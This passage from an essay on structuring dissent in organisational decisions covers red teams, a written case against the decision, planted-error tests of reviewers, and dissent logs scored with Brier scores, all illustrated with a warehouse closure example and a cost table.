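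The firm gives two people two days to investigate. In the daily delivery records, they find that arrivals at the remaining dock stop for several days every spring. They visit the crew and ask what happened on those dates. This works better than asking whether the dock is reliable, because people who have adapted to a problem may sincerely call the dock reliable. Two more crew members describe the flood, and one has a photograph. Their confirmation helps even though the supervisor has already reported the flood, because groups tend to distrust a fact that only one member can vouch for. The work takes time, and managers may resent outsiders questioning their staff.

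Another procedure is to make someone write and defend the case against the decision. In her interview with Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth describes how the investment firm Finchwood Capital does this. After researching a stock and deciding to buy it, its staff spend several days writing out why the decision is wrong, and then have to defend what they wrote under questioning. She calls the result "like a clone of authentic dissent" and thinks it is about as close as a firm can get without a real dissenter.

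The interviewer also asked how the practice had affected the company's performance, and Nemeth gave no figures. Her experiments with assigned critics are a reason to doubt that it helps, but an analyst who spends three days looking for flaws in her own decision might talk herself out of it. AI threatens the practice because a system could write the memo in a few minutes without the analyst doing any of that thinking. Questioning the analyst then becomes the important part, and she should answer without the memo in front of her.

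At the warehouse firm, the accountant favored closure in her private note, so the manager asks her to write the case against it. She works out that subletting half of the second building would recover most of the savings and keep two loading bays. The exercise helps the firm notice an option nobody had priced. It also makes it easier for everyone else to voice objections, because the firm has asked for opposition and a respected colleague has supplied it.

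Some people will still disagree after all this, and the manager should have to answer each of them in person. She restates the objection until the objector agrees that she has understood it, then says what evidence she checked and what would change her mind. This protects the third step, hearing. The evidence for it is indirect. It comes from the research on futility, which is relevant because a meeting like this is one of the few ways to show staff that speaking up can change something.

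The meeting takes perhaps an hour, and the dissenter has to give up anonymity. Where psychological safety is low, a colleague may need to speak for him. A fluent manager can also prevail without being right, particularly if the AI system has written her a 26th reply that morning, so she should have to bring a record or a witness. In this case she first cites the maintenance log, but to restate the supervisor's point she has to say that the log doesn't record floods.

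The remaining step is to act on it, and the manager's own rule helps. She had said that the remaining site must ship on all but two working days a year, and the flood lasted four. She could change the rule, but only in front of people who know why she is changing it. She decides to sublet half of the second building and keep the two bays.

### After the decision

A firm can test whether its reviewers are any good by planting known errors in an analysis and counting how many they catch. It can't tell from a single decision.

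Medical researchers have tested doctors by giving them AI suggestions that contain errors. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, describes a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Lahore, Pakistan. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases. Half of them had accurate AI suggestions throughout, and the other half had suggestions with errors in three of the cases. The first group averaged 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and the second averaged 73.3 percent. In one case, the AI supported a wrong diagnosis by citing a muscle test that the physicians had never received. A firm could plant the same kind of error in its own test by using an AI reply that cites a record missing from the file. Since all the physicians took the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, but the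 errors clearly still lowered their scores.

Blanchard and colleagues complain that most studies record only whether people relied on wrong output, not whether they doubted it or checked it. A firm can record all of this. If nobody flagged a planted error, the reviewers aren't noticing errors. If three people opened the source and saw the mismatch but the error still reached the final version, either they didn't speak up or they weren't heard.

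A catch rate based on a few planted errors is imprecise. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the rate is 60 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 percent, so most firms would have to pool results over a year or more. The overall rate can also obscure differences between types of error. The reviewers who caught 12 might have found nine of the ten errors visible in the files but three of the ten that only staff could recognize, such as a claim that a certain bay takes refrigerated trucks. The firm needs the second rate, which is harder to measure because whoever plants such errors has to learn the local facts first.

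Planting errors in real analyses risks leaving one in place when the decision is made, so an auditor would have to keep a sealed list of the errors and remove them beforehand. Practice analyses avoid that risk, but reviewers may read more carefully if they know it is an exercise. Some reviewers will also feel, correctly, that the firm is trying to trick them.

A dissent log records each unresolved objection as a prediction that someone can check later. For example, the supervisor might give a 95 percent chance that the remaining dock will be unusable for at least one working day before the end of June, while the AI analysis implies 5 percent. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the prediction comes true, the supervisor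 scores (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025 and the analysis scores (1 − 0.05)² = 0.9025.

The firm has to score each warning in the log by whether the prediction came true, not by how much damage followed. Because the firm kept two bays in the second building, a flood next April would cost it almost nothing, and a log of losses would make the supervisor's warning look like a false alarm. Dissenters who are often wrong can also be worth hearing. If checking an objection costs $500 and a correct one saves $20,000, people who are right one time in ten still save the firm an average of $2,000 for every $500 spent.

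Logging each objection with a dated prediction gives someone a reason to revisit the decision while it can still be changed. The log should also help dissenters whose past predictions were accurate get a hearing. No known study has measured whether such logs reduce errors. They could do harm if accuracy scores affected pay or promotion, because the easiest way to protect a good score is to log only safe objections or none.

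### What the whole procedure costs

For the warehouse decision, the hours might look like this:

| Procedure | Staff hours |
|---|---|
| Private notes from eight people | 4 |
| Second look by the same people, with the rebuttals | 4 |
| Red team of two for two days | 32 |
| Written case against the decision | 24 |
| Manager's meeting with the supervisor | 2 |
| Dissent log | 1 |
| Total | 67 |

At $60 an hour, this comes to about $4,000. If a mistaken closure would cost the firm $200,000, the procedure breaks even if it lowers the chance of that mistake by two percentage points. Few everyday decisions could justify the expense. Ghosh and colleagues found that two exercises together did worse than one, which is another reason not to put every decision through every step.

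The example also favors the procedure by assuming that someone thought to include a shift supervisor and ask about trucks. If the coordinator had invited only managers, the private notes would not have mentioned the flood, and the firm would have depended on the red team to spot a gap in the delivery records and ask the crew about it. With the supervisor included, the private notes and the meeting alone would have taken six hours, or $360, and the manager would have learned about the flood, but she would probably not have thought of subletting half the building.
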